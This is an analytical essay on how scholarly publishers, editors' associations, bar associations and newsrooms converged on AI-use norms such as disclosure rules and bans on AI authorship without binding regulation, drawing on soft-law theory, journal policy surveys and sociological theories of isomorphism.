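# How professional bodies converge on AI-use norms without binding regulation

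## What professional bodies are and how they make rules without law

A professional body is an organisation that sets standards for an occupation or a field. Bar associations do this for lawyers, editors' committees for scholarly journals, press councils for news outlets and learned societies for academic disciplines. Publishers and conferences also count as professional bodies when they set such standards, since researchers must meet them to publish. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations of all these kinds began to write AI-use norms, which are shared rules on when and how members of a field may use AI in their work and what they must declare.

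Journals adopted rules on AI use quickly. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of a standard citation ranking. By January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose their use of AI, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI outright and two allowed it without any declaration. By October 2025, nearly 800 more had a disclosure rule, raising the share from about 70 percent to roughly 85 percent. There were fewer separate decisions than journals, because a large publisher can set the policy for all its titles at once.

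The rules are also similar, at least at the core. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (Chigwada and Ngulube, 2026) compares the policies of Emerald, Frontiers, Sage, and Taylor and Francis. All four publishers refuse to list an AI tool as an author and hold the human author accountable for whatever the tool produced, though they differ on much of the detail. Lawyers' organisations also issued similar guidance at around the same time. *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* (Walter, 2026) lists ethics opinions on AI from Florida, North Carolina, Texas, Oregon and the American Bar Association, all published between January 2024 and February 2025.

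The law required almost none of these rules. Even the European Commission, which can propose binding law, chose guidelines for AI in research. Its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are already in their fourth version. The question is why so many organisations wrote such similar rules so quickly without being legally required to.

### The rule-makers and their powers

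The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has the widest membership in scholarly publishing. According to University Affairs' *How to COPE with issues in publication ethics*, it began in 1997 as an informal meeting of a few British medical editors, later became a registered charity, and has about 11,500 members. COPE publishes position statements on matters its guidance does not yet cover, and it issued one on AI in February 2023. Under the statement, AI tools cannot be authors, and authors who use them must disclose which tool they used and how. Other organisations could adopt the text, as the American Mathematical Society's publications committee did. The society reprints it in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

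COPE's power over its members comes from its control of membership. Members agree to comply with the Core Practices, a set of ethical principles, and the trustees COPE appoints may suspend a member. The procedure in COPE (2019) runs from probation to expulsion and removal from the organisation's website. COPE added this procedure late, and acknowledged that its complaints process had previously suffered from "the absence of any defined enforcement mechanism". The subcommittee that replaced the old one is tasked with helping the parties settle a dispute and has no mandate to judge it.

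The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is far smaller. Its members are the editors of fewer than twenty journals, among them *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a few representatives of other organisations. Many other journals follow its Recommendations, which cover how to conduct, report and publish medical research, but the committee has no authority over them. It used to keep a public list of journals that claimed to follow the Recommendations. In April 2025 it decided to drop the list because many of those journals did not adhere to the Recommendations and it had no way to check compliance.

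The World Association of Medical Editors, which has a seat on the ICMJE, also writes voluntary recommendations for editors. Its advice on chatbots is unusually detailed. According to Chigwada and Ngulube's summary, authors who generate research results with a chatbot should report the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool's version.

Commercial publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature have a more direct power as gatekeepers, meaning they can withhold something that the people who follow their rules want, in this case publication. The framework in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* covers reviewers and editors as well as authors. Machine learning conferences hold the same power over their field, where a conference paper often counts for as much as a journal article and a programme committee can reject a submission without review.

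The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organisation for lawyers, drafts Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind nobody until a state adopts them. Every state has adopted rules based at least partly on the model. The ABA and the state bars also publish ethics opinions, which explain how the conduct rules apply to new situations. The powers of the state bars differ. Lawyers in Florida must belong to the Florida Bar, which prosecutes misconduct before the state's supreme court. Lawyers join the New York State Bar Association by choice, and New York's courts run the disciplinary system. The association still publishes extensive guidance, including the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cover topics from competence and confidentiality to the use of AI tools for finding clients.

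In journalism, employers hold most of the disciplinary power. A newsroom can discipline or dismiss a reporter who breaks its AI policy. A press council, which hears complaints about the conduct of news outlets, can usually impose nothing stronger than a published reprimand.

### Soft law and its three dimensions

Scholars call such rules soft law, meaning written rules that guide conduct but that no court or state agency enforces as law. The idea has been most useful in the study of relations between states, where governments often sign declarations they do not intend to be binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes hard from soft law along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which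 third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding, and it involved almost no delegation. On the obligation scale, Abbott and colleagues put recommendations and guidelines near the bottom, just above texts with an explicit statement that they are not meant to be binding.

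The scheme was designed for treaties, so it applies to editors and lawyers only by analogy, but it helps distinguish between rules that are all called "guidelines".

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendation on AI disclosure | Low | Moderate | Low |
| A journal's submission rule | Higher, as a condition of publication | Moderate | Low: the journal's own editor decides |
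| Bar ethics opinion | Low for the opinion, high for the conduct rules behind it | Low to moderate | High: disciplinary bodies and courts |

Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of a section on AI that ICMJE (2026) added to the Recommendations in January 2026, a journal "should require" authors to disclose AI-assisted technologies when they submit. This is a weak obligation on journals. The text is fairly exact that the declaration goes in both the cover letter and the paper, but much less exact about which uses authors need to disclose. In ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, the committee treats spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable, while editors have to weigh AI-generated content in context.

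A journal can turn the recommendation into a requirement by writing that authors "must" disclose AI use. BCMJ, a Canadian medical journal, does this in its submission rule, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, which the publisher presents as an adaptation of the ICMJE text, also uses "must". Disclosure is then a condition of publishing in the journal but not a legal duty, and an author who objects can submit the paper elsewhere. Delegation stays low because the journal's own editor applies the rule.

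Bar opinions are often vaguer than journal rules. According to WashU Law's *Legal Ethics*, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 leaves lawyers to verify AI output with a level of review that suits the task and the tool. Such wording would be a weakness in a journal policy, but it matters less in law. Abbott and colleagues explain that legal systems can work with broad standards such as "due care" because courts and agencies interpret them case by case. Without such a third party, the people a vague norm is supposed to govern usually have to interpret it themselves, as when an author has to decide whether a paragraph polished by a chatbot counts as "AI use." In a survey that Heaton (2026) reported for Oxford University Press in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 74 percent of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose AI use.

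A more precise rule is not always more restrictive, however. Abbott and colleagues point out that a "drive slowly" sign may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers normally go 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Similarly, a cautious author might declare a grammar check under a vague rule but not under an exact one.

Even so, bar guidance has been growing more specific. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, New York lawyers should not charge clients for hours that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool. The Florida Bar has drafted an opinion that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, should never take depositions or negotiate claims. Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the draft faced a committee vote in December 2026, with a final vote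 by the board of governors likely in the spring. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a New York City Bar committee wants to add AI provisions to the Model Rules. This would make the guidance more binding, since states could then adopt the provisions as enforceable conduct rules.

Organisations have practical reasons to keep their rules non-binding. Abbott and colleagues find such arrangements common where people contest the norms and guard their autonomy, and both conditions hold among editors. Organisations can also rewrite a non-binding rule easily, without a legislature, which helps when the technology changes every few months. *PLOS Medicine* is one of many journals to have revised its AI policies, as Routledge (2026) explains in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

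### Sanctions without regulation

These organisations have penalties even without binding regulation. An editor can reject a paper before publication. After publication, according to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, an editor who suspects misconduct can inform the author's university and funders, attach a public expression of concern to the article and, if an investigation confirms the suspicion, retract it. The committee says that failure to disclose AI use may in some circumstances amount to misconduct, which could lead to these penalties.

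Editors use these powers. Monnerat's *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* describes a case in which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a retraction after the authors said they had edited an image with an AI tool and had not known about the journal's AI policies. No state agency was involved, but a retraction from one of the most prestigious journals in medicine seriously damages a researcher's reputation.

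Lawyers face heavier penalties, and for them the phrase "without law" is only partly true. Nobody can discipline a lawyer merely for ignoring an advisory opinion, but the opinion interprets conduct rules, and failure to comply with one of those is, in the wording North Dakota Courts publish, "a basis for invoking the disciplinary process". That process can end in suspension or the loss of a licence. A lawyer who files invented citations from a chatbot would face a charge under the existing rules on competence and candour, and the AI opinion would make it hard to plead ignorance. The profession still treats punishment as a last resort. The D.C. Bar's commentary on its rules puts understanding and voluntary compliance first, peer and public opinion second, and disciplinary proceedings last.

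All these penalties depend on someone noticing the breach, which is harder with AI use than with a missed filing deadline. The ICMJE warns editors that authors may not disclose their AI use even when asked.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

A swimming pool might put up a sign telling people to shower before they get in. Adoption is whether the sign is up, compliance is whether swimmers shower, and effect is whether the water is cleaner as a result. Swimmers may ignore the sign, or they may shower and the water may still be dirty because dirt comes in through a broken filter.

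People who discuss AI rules often treat the three as one. The 3,556 journals with disclosure rules are evidence only of adoption. On compliance, He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. That is a rough measure, since the sample includes papers by authors who used no AI and papers in journals without a rule, but it is hard to reconcile with widespread compliance. Sociologists call a gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. It can happen without bad faith, because many authors do not know what the rule requires, as the Oxford survey suggests, and some rules ask for more than a small organisation can manage. Walter objects that the ABA's opinion expects training records, vendor checks and a written AI policy, which a large firm can assign to a committee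 but a lawyer working alone cannot.

Effect is the least studied of the three. Editors worry about harms such as false statements, invented references and plagiarism. Honest declarations from every author would not by themselves remove any of these, because an author can disclose using a chatbot and still fail to check what it wrote. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization for a similar reason. If a rule counted as law only when people obeyed it, nobody could ask whether making it law had increased obedience.

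### Frontier developers

The same distinctions apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between September 2023 and May 2024, each of these three published what is now called a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for (help with making biological weapons, for instance) and what it will do if it finds them. Like the journals, they did so before any law required it. But while the ICMJE writes rules for authors and a bar association writes them for lawyers, a developer writes its framework for itself and mostly judges its own compliance. When the three frameworks were published, no equivalent of an editor or a disciplinary court could hold back a model whose developer had broken its own promises.

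## How publishers' AI policies spread and how far they agree

Scholarly publishing has the fullest record of how AI-use norms spread, because journals post their rules online and researchers have counted and compared them several times since 2023. The first rules dealt with the narrow question of whether a chatbot could be a paper's author.

### From chatbot authors to a shared position

In December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT's release, the journal *Oncoscience* published the essay *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager* (Zhavoronkov, 2022), which presented its text as a collaboration with ChatGPT and listed OpenAI as an affiliation. In January 2023 an Elsevier journal, *Nurse Education in Practice*, credited ChatGPT as a coauthor alongside Siobhan O'Connor. *Can ChatGPT be your coauthor?* describes the dispute that followed among publishers, editors and researchers. Nature's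 *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) counted at least four articles that credited ChatGPT as an author.

Publishers reacted within weeks. On 26 January 2023 the *Science* family of journals announced the strictest rule. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that text from ChatGPT was not original work because it was "plagiarized from ChatGPT", and that using it would be scientific misconduct on a par with altering images. His post, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, exempted data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI. The rule was nearly a ban, but authors could still use AI text with explicit permission from the editors, according to the policy text that Vinson and Kmec's *AI in Publishing* later cited as *Science*'s starting point.

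Springer Nature and Elsevier took a softer line in the same week, refusing to list ChatGPT as an author but letting researchers use it if they disclosed how. *Nature*'s policy, which Vinson and Kmec also reproduce, rules out ChatGPT as an author because authors are accountable for their work and a language model cannot be. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Springer Nature published nearly 3,000 journals at the time and Elsevier about 2,800. Together, the two publishers' policies covered more journals than He and Bu later sampled.

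Associations of editors issued their own statements at about the same time, and some named the statements they drew on. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) was early, and on 3 February 2023 the *Journal of Global Health* adopted its recommendations as journal policy. In *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts*, Marušić (2023) set out the argument that a chatbot cannot approve a final manuscript, or understand or legally sign a conflict-of-interest statement. Ten days later COPE issued its position statement. In the version AMS reprints, COPE says it "joins" WAME and the JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals. The board of the Council of Science Editors approved a section on AI on 6 April. Jackson, Landis and colleagues (2023), who drafted it, wrote that journals would have to rely on authors' own declarations until they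 could use detection tools widely. WAME issued another text on 31 May, according to the reference list of Harvard Medical School's *Use of AI Tools in Scholarly Publications*, and the ICMJE also added AI to its Recommendations that year.

The authorship rule also spread beyond English-language publishing. In February 2023 the *Jinan Journal*, published by Jinan University in China, announced that it would reject papers with an AI coauthor. According to Asia News Network's *Chinese academic journal bans listing AI chatbot as co-author* (2023), contributors who had used AI tools also had to explain how they used them and show that their work was original.

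*Science* gave up its near-ban on 16 November 2023. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that the new rules let authors include AI-written text if they said so in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. They also had to give the full prompt, the tool and its version. AI still could not be an author, reviewers could not use it, and AI-generated images needed an editor's permission. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had begun with a "very restrictive stance" while they waited to see which uses scientists would accept. They said the new advice reflected changes at several organisations, including the ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors.

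The strictest large publisher had thus adopted the position that Springer Nature and Elsevier had held since January. An MIT Communication Lab overview (2023, updated November 2026) describes this as the shared position of most publishers, including *Science*, the JAMA Network, PLOS, Sage and Taylor & Francis. Outright bans became rare. He and Bu found 27 as of January 2025, or about one journal in 190.

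### How many journals have a rule

Each study of journals' AI policies counted something different, so their rising counts do not form a single series. Ganjavi and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2024) examined the 100 largest academic publishers and 100 highly ranked journals. A study by He and Bu covered the top quarter of journals in all fields. Three surveys from 2026 focus on single medical fields. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues) and *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues) each cover the author instructions of 100 top-ranked journals. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal) examines 25 orthopaedic journals and seven general medical ones.

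| Study | Sample | When | Share with an AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganjavi and colleagues | 100 largest publishers | October 2023 | 24% |
| Ganjavi and colleagues | 100 highly ranked journals | October 2023 | 87% |
| He and Bu | 5,114 journals, all fields | January 2025 | 70% |
| He and Bu | The same journals | October 2025 | About 85% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 endocrinology journals | November 2024 to July 2025 | 84% |
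| Kirby and colleagues | 100 neurology journals | November 2024 to July 2025 | 97% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals | March to April 2026 | 91% |

The 24 percent is a share of publishers, but Kelly and colleagues cite it as a share of journals, which makes the 91 percent in their own sample look like a huge rise. Among leading journals, the share was already 87 percent in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The drop from 87 to 70 percent does not mean that journals withdrew their policies, since the 70 percent comes from He and Bu's sample, which is fifty times larger and reaches well beyond the best-known titles.

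Only He and Bu surveyed the same journals at two dates, so theirs is the only measure of growth in the table. They collected the policies by hand in January 2025 and with a web crawl in October, so some of the growth may come from the crawl finding pages that a human reader missed. They also counted only rules on authors' use of AI to generate text, so a journal that regulated only AI images or peer review appears as having no policy.

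The two fields surveyed at the same time differ by 13 points. Journal prestige does not seem to explain such gaps. Kirby and colleagues found no significant correlation between a neurology journal's AI policies and its rank or impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite it. They suggest that publishers set these policies centrally.

### Measuring agreement clause by clause

Convergence is the growth of agreement over time between the rules of separate organisations. To measure it, one needs a figure for agreement and at least two dates. A simple figure is the chance that two journals drawn at random take the same position on a clause. If a share *p* of journals holds a position, the chance that both draws hold it is *p* × *p*. Adding this up over all the positions gives the chance of a match:

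agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The result is 1 when every journal takes the same position. With three possible positions (yes, no and not stated), its minimum is one third, when journals split evenly among them.

Of the 84 endocrinology journals that mentioned AI, 78 refused to accept an AI tool as an author and six took no position. The shares are 0.929 and 0.071, their squares are 0.862 and 0.005, and the sum is about 0.87. Two journals drawn at random would therefore agree on AI authorship almost nine times in ten. On AI-generated content, 22 journals allowed it, 38 prohibited it and 24 did not say. The squares of 0.262, 0.452 and 0.286 add up to about 0.35, barely above the minimum. (The formula lets the same journal come up twice. Ruling that out lowers each figure by less than 0.01.)

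The same calculation works for every clause that the endocrinology and neurology surveys share. The counts are in the order yes, no, not stated.

| Clause | Endocrinology (84 journals) | Agreement | Neurology (97 journals) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool may be an author | 0, 78, 6 | 0.87 | 0, 97, 0 | 1.00 |
| Authors must disclose AI use | 79, 0, 5 | 0.89 | 96, 1, 0 | 0.98 |
| AI may help write the manuscript | 64, 1, 19 | 0.63 | 93, 0, 4 | 0.92 |
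| AI may generate content | 22, 38, 24 | 0.35 | 77, 16, 4 | 0.66 |
| AI may generate images | 50, 5, 29 | 0.48 | 37, 39, 21 | 0.35 |

In both fields, journals agree almost completely on authorship and disclosure, but much less on what researchers may do with AI tools. Journals also give up very little by agreeing on authorship. Kelly and colleagues call the authorship clause "largely symbolic", because an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper in any case.

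A low agreement score can mean that journals have no stated position or that their positions conflict. Endocrinology journals score only 0.48 on AI images mainly because 29 of them have no stated position; of the rest, 50 allow such images and 5 prohibit them. In neurology, 37 journals allow AI images and 39 prohibit them, so the chance that two neurology journals with stated positions agree is 0.50. After a rejection, an author may have to redraw a figure before submitting the paper to another journal.

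Some of the difference between the two fields may come from how the researchers read the policies. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley publish 59 of the 100 endocrinology journals and 47 of the 100 neurology journals, so one would expect similar rules. Yet the endocrinology team found that 38 journals prohibit AI-generated content, while the neurology team found only 16. Both teams worked at Oklahoma State University and used similar forms, but different people read the policies, and the line between "manuscript writing" and "content generation" is hard to draw. The figures for those two clauses are rougher than the figures for authorship and disclosure, because policies usually cover each of those in one plain sentence.

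He and Bu's data show convergence in the strict sense, an increase in agreement over time. When their journals are sorted into four groups (disclosure required, no policy, ban, and use without disclosure), the chance that two journals fall in the same group rises from about 0.57 in January 2025 to about 0.74 in October. Most of this increase came from journals that had no policy and then adopted the usual one. Of the journals that already had a policy in January, 99 percent required disclosure, so there was hardly any disagreement among them to begin with.

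Journals with the same publisher often share a policy, which inflates agreement. Kelly and colleagues found identical policies at all nine of the Elsevier journals they sampled. Wolters Kluwer has no central policy, and its eight journals in the sample ranged from having a strict policy to having none. One journal had changed publishers and still displayed its old publisher's AI policy. Shared ownership cannot explain most of the agreement, however, because most matches are between journals with different publishers. In the endocrinology sample, two journals picked at random have only about a 12 percent chance of sharing one of the three biggest publishers.

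Few journals mention the associations whose core clauses they share. Among the endocrinology journals, 12 included a COPE statement, nine an ICMJE statement and none a WAME statement. Among the neurology journals, the counts were 26, 14 and 10. Publishers either adopted the associations' rules without attribution or arrived at the same rules separately, and these counts don't show which.

### Where the shared rules stop

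In *AI Governance in Scholarly Publishing*, Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026) analysed twenty policy documents from publishers, research societies, open-access platforms and universities. They used several text-analysis methods, including grouping words into topics and scoring which words set a document apart. They found that the documents converge in structure, but they call this convergence superficial because it does not extend to the parts that deal with enforcement, such as the sections on prohibited uses. Twenty documents is a small sample, and similar wording does not necessarily mean similar rules. Still, the result fits the clause counts, where the ban on AI authors is nearly universal and other prohibitions vary.

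Many journals' AI policies leave out clauses that are important for the reliability of research. Of the 29 journals with a policy in the orthopaedic survey, 28 required disclosure and 28 held authors accountable for checking AI-assisted content. Only 66 percent had a rule on figures and images, 62 percent mentioned fabricated or false content, 48 percent covered AI-generated references and 41 percent covered data analysis. These omissions matter because fabricated references and altered data can mislead other researchers in ways that polished prose cannot.

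Journals differ even on how authors should disclose AI use. Eleven of the orthopaedic survey's journals wanted the statement in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places. Editors also disagree about how detailed it should be. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical editors. An audience member there had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* advised reporting the broad pattern. Minge Xie, who co-edits a statistics journal, agreed that editors needed an account of the process and not a file of prompts. But Yulin Hswen of *JAMA* considered the prompts, versions and dates essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

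The panel agreed that authors are responsible for their papers but disagreed about how much of the thinking they may leave to AI. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had reservations about using AI to generate research ideas. Jun Yan, co-editor of the *Journal of Data Science*, would allow AI to help with ideas and proofs, though his co-editor preferred to limit its use for generating ideas. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI-specific policy at the time and relied on its general rules on authorship and integrity. When a journal has no AI policy, its editors may therefore think the existing rules are enough.

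Penalties also vary. In May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* treated any breach of its AI policy as misrepresentation, and the journal could reject or retract the paper and notify the author's institution. *Science* threatened a finding of misconduct in January 2023, but in its November revision it wrote only that editors "may decline to move forward" with a paper if AI was used inappropriately.

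### The revisions of 2026

Publishers rewrote many of these policies in 2026. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January, and most of the large publishers' revisions followed between June and December.

Springer Nature's updated framework, described in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (10 September), puts less weight on whether someone used AI than on how they used it, what effect it could have and whether a person stayed in control. Improving language or cleaning data carries limited risk, while suggesting methods or helping to interpret results needs more oversight and transparency. Authors may not have AI generate their conclusions, and reviewers may not delegate a review to it. Older disclosure rules treated correcting a comma and suggesting a hypothesis alike. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, would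 go further. He objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped, and he proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work.

Elsevier had reached a similar result in June by listing tasks. Authors may use AI to summarise literature, identify research gaps, generate ideas and draw explanatory diagrams, according to *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026). In January 2023, editors at Elsevier and Springer Nature had seen clearer language as the main benefit. Under the revised rules, AI may help with a flow chart or a timeline, but it may not create or alter a microscope image, a radiology scan or any other image used as evidence. If other publishers adopt this distinction between explanatory images and evidence, it could settle some of the disagreement over images in the neurology survey, which classed journals only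 as allowing AI images, prohibiting them or not mentioning them.

Other publishers moved in roughly the same direction. The American Physical Society had allowed authors and reviewers to use AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing, and Knowledgespeak reports that the society's new framework permits more. Oxford University Press revised its guidelines on the same day as Springer Nature. According to Heaton, Oxford expects book and article authors to be open about any "significant" use. PLOS had also revised its policies by 2 December, when its medical journal published *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

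The JAMA Network used to allow AI use generally, as long as authors disclosed it. Its update is more mixed, with permissions and prohibitions that depend on the type of article. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the update covers a number of specific uses and gives reasons for prohibiting some of them. According to Yan and colleagues, authors may use AI for research and for preparing manuscripts if they disclose it fully, but not to draft opinion articles, letters or replies to reviewers, or to produce clinical images.

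By contrast, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has a deliberately precautionary policy, dated 7 October. BJPS (2026) reasons that philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI, and that an overly strict policy does less harm than an overly lax one. The journal strongly discourages authors from using AI to produce arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work, or to make their prose more readable. The more they do so, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. Authors may use AI to compile early reading lists and, in some cases, to write code for formal models. They must declare every use and supply the exact prompts for anything more complex than translation.

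When a researcher asks a chatbot to smooth the English of a finished draft, the rules depend on the journal. An Elsevier journal requires a declaration for restructured sentences but not for corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. At the *American Journal of Political Science*, Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, require authors to disclose any AI tool in both the manuscript and the submission questionnaire. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* requires a statement directly after the abstract and may reject the paper because of the smoothing itself. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires an AI statement in every published paper, and in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) promise no "penalty" for using AI. In the AI statement for that editorial, Jackson declared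 Google searches because Google returns AI overviews. A survey would count the four journals as agreeing because all of them require disclosure, though they differ on what authors must disclose and whether AI use can lead to rejection.

These differences reflect a disagreement about what a paper is for. If a journal exists to publish reliable results, it makes sense to sort uses of AI by the risk of error. At the statistics panel, Xie argued that editors should judge a paper on its merits, as long as the authors are open about their methods and the intellectual work is theirs. The philosophy journal's policy describes its discipline as one "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding and not only at producing truths. On that view, even a sound argument from a chatbot is inadequate, because no person had to understand anything to produce it. A practical weakness of the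 strict approach is that the journal depends on authors to declare their AI use honestly, and declaring it increases the risk of rejection.

Whether agreement is loosening depends on the clause. All the revisions whose terms are given here keep people accountable for the work and require some form of disclosure, and none accepts an AI author. On permitted uses, Elsevier lists generating ideas among the things AI can help with, while the philosophy journal may reject a paper for using AI that way. That gap is about as wide as the one between Elsevier and *Science* in January 2023. But the philosophy journal is only one among thousands, and the two publishers with the most titles in the medical surveys are both moving towards rules that depend on the task. Researchers will need a new survey to establish whether agreement is loosening, because Kelly and colleagues finished collecting policies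 in April 2026, before any of the summer and autumn revisions. That survey will also need finer categories than "yes" and "no", because neither fits a rule that allows a workflow diagram but forbids a microscope image.

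## Why organisations in one field come to resemble one another

Nearly every journal with an AI policy refuses to list a chatbot as an author, but few name the association whose clause they use. Sociologists have studied this kind of similarity since the 1970s, mostly among schools, hospitals and companies. Their best-known theory holds that three kinds of pressure make organisations become alike. The AI rules of journals, bar associations and newsrooms provide a test of each.

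### DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations are so similar, when other scholars were asking why there are so many kinds. They looked for the answer in the organisational field, which consists of all the organisations in one recognised area of life, from those that produce similar goods or services to their suppliers, customers and regulators. Scholarly publishing is such a field, with publishers, editors' associations, research funders and the universities that buy subscriptions. A field takes shape gradually as its organisations deal with one another more often, some come to dominate, all have more information to handle, and they begin to see themselves as part of a common enterprise.

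Organisations in a young field vary widely, but as the field matures they come to look alike because each one tries to deal sensibly with uncertainty and constraint. DiMaggio and Powell called this institutional isomorphism. They distinguished it from market competition, which makes firms alike by driving out the inefficient ones. Institutional isomorphism can continue even when nobody has evidence that the shared form works better.

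An organisation faces coercive pressure from the organisations it depends on and from the expectations of the wider society. A factory installs pollution controls because the law requires them, and a subsidiary keeps its accounts the way its parent company wants. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that does not know what to do copies one that seems successful. In DiMaggio and Powell's best-known example, the Japanese government of the late nineteenth century sent officers to study the French courts, army and police and the British navy and postal system. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training who belong to the same associations tend to see a problem in the same way, whichever organisation employs them.

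The article also includes a dozen hypotheses about when each pressure should be strong.

| Pressure | Conditions that should strengthen it | AI rules that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | An organisation depends heavily on another, or has few other sources of money and support | A journal that takes its policy from its publisher |
| Mimetic | People do not know which means lead to which ends, or the organisation's goals are ambiguous | A bar association that copies another's opinion |
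| Normative | An organisation hires on academic credentials, and its managers are active in professional associations | Editors who serve on several associations' committees |

DiMaggio and Powell also expected a field to converge faster when it has few visible models to choose from. After November 2022, nearly all these conditions held at once for journals, bars and newsrooms. The technology was new, nobody knew which rules would work, the people writing them were trained professionals, and there were only a few early policies to look at. Convergence was fast, as the theory predicts. But the theory would predict the same whichever of the three pressures was responsible, and DiMaggio and Powell warned that the three are not always distinct in practice.

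### Legitimacy as a reason to adopt a rule

An older argument explains why a form might spread even if it doesn't work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the policies, job titles and departments that their society regards as proper, and that doing so improves their legitimacy and chances of survival, "independent of the immediate efficacy" of what they adopt. Once psychologists had developed a theory of how to select staff, for instance, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations. Meyer and Rowan called these forms myths, meaning that people take them for granted as the rational way to reach a goal, whatever the results.

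Meyer and Rowan wrote that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", which gives a journal or law firm a good reason to have an AI policy even if nobody consults it. They also expected organisations to keep a gap between formal rules and daily work, because close inspection would expose how poorly the two match. Managers then rely on confidence and good faith. Journals do the same when they ask authors to declare their AI use but cannot reliably check.

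Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, connects the two theories by arguing that as more organisations conform to a myth, the myth becomes more firmly established and organisations in the field become more alike. Isomorphism is the result of this diffusion.

If organisations are seeking legitimacy, they should agree most on clauses that are visible and easy to adopt, and least on those that would burden them. Journals' policies fit this pattern, agreeing almost unanimously on AI authorship but differing widely on AI-generated content and images. But the same pattern would appear if every editor had thought the matter through, because whether a chatbot can take responsibility for a paper is an easier question than whether it may redraw a diagram.

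### Journals that inherit a policy

A journal that adopts its publisher's AI policy looks like a clear case of coercive pressure, much like the subsidiary and its accounts. In the orthopaedic survey by Kelly and colleagues, Elsevier's journals had identical policies, while policies varied at Wolters Kluwer, which has no central policy. This rough comparison fits the theory's prediction that resemblance is strongest where a parent company imposes a rule, although the two publishers had only 17 journals in the survey. One journal changed publishers but kept displaying its old publisher's policy, which suggests that journals may have little to do with the choice.

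Counting journals can overstate the number of separate decisions. The survey's 32 journals form 496 pairs, and 36 of those pairs, about 7 percent, match because both journals belong to Elsevier, which made one decision. Counting the nine Elsevier journals as a single case leaves at most 24 separate decisions. The effect is much larger across publishing as a whole. Springer Nature and Elsevier had about 5,800 journals between them in January 2023, and two announcements in the same week set the position of both companies, so a survey that counts journals can record hundreds of adoptions for a single decision.

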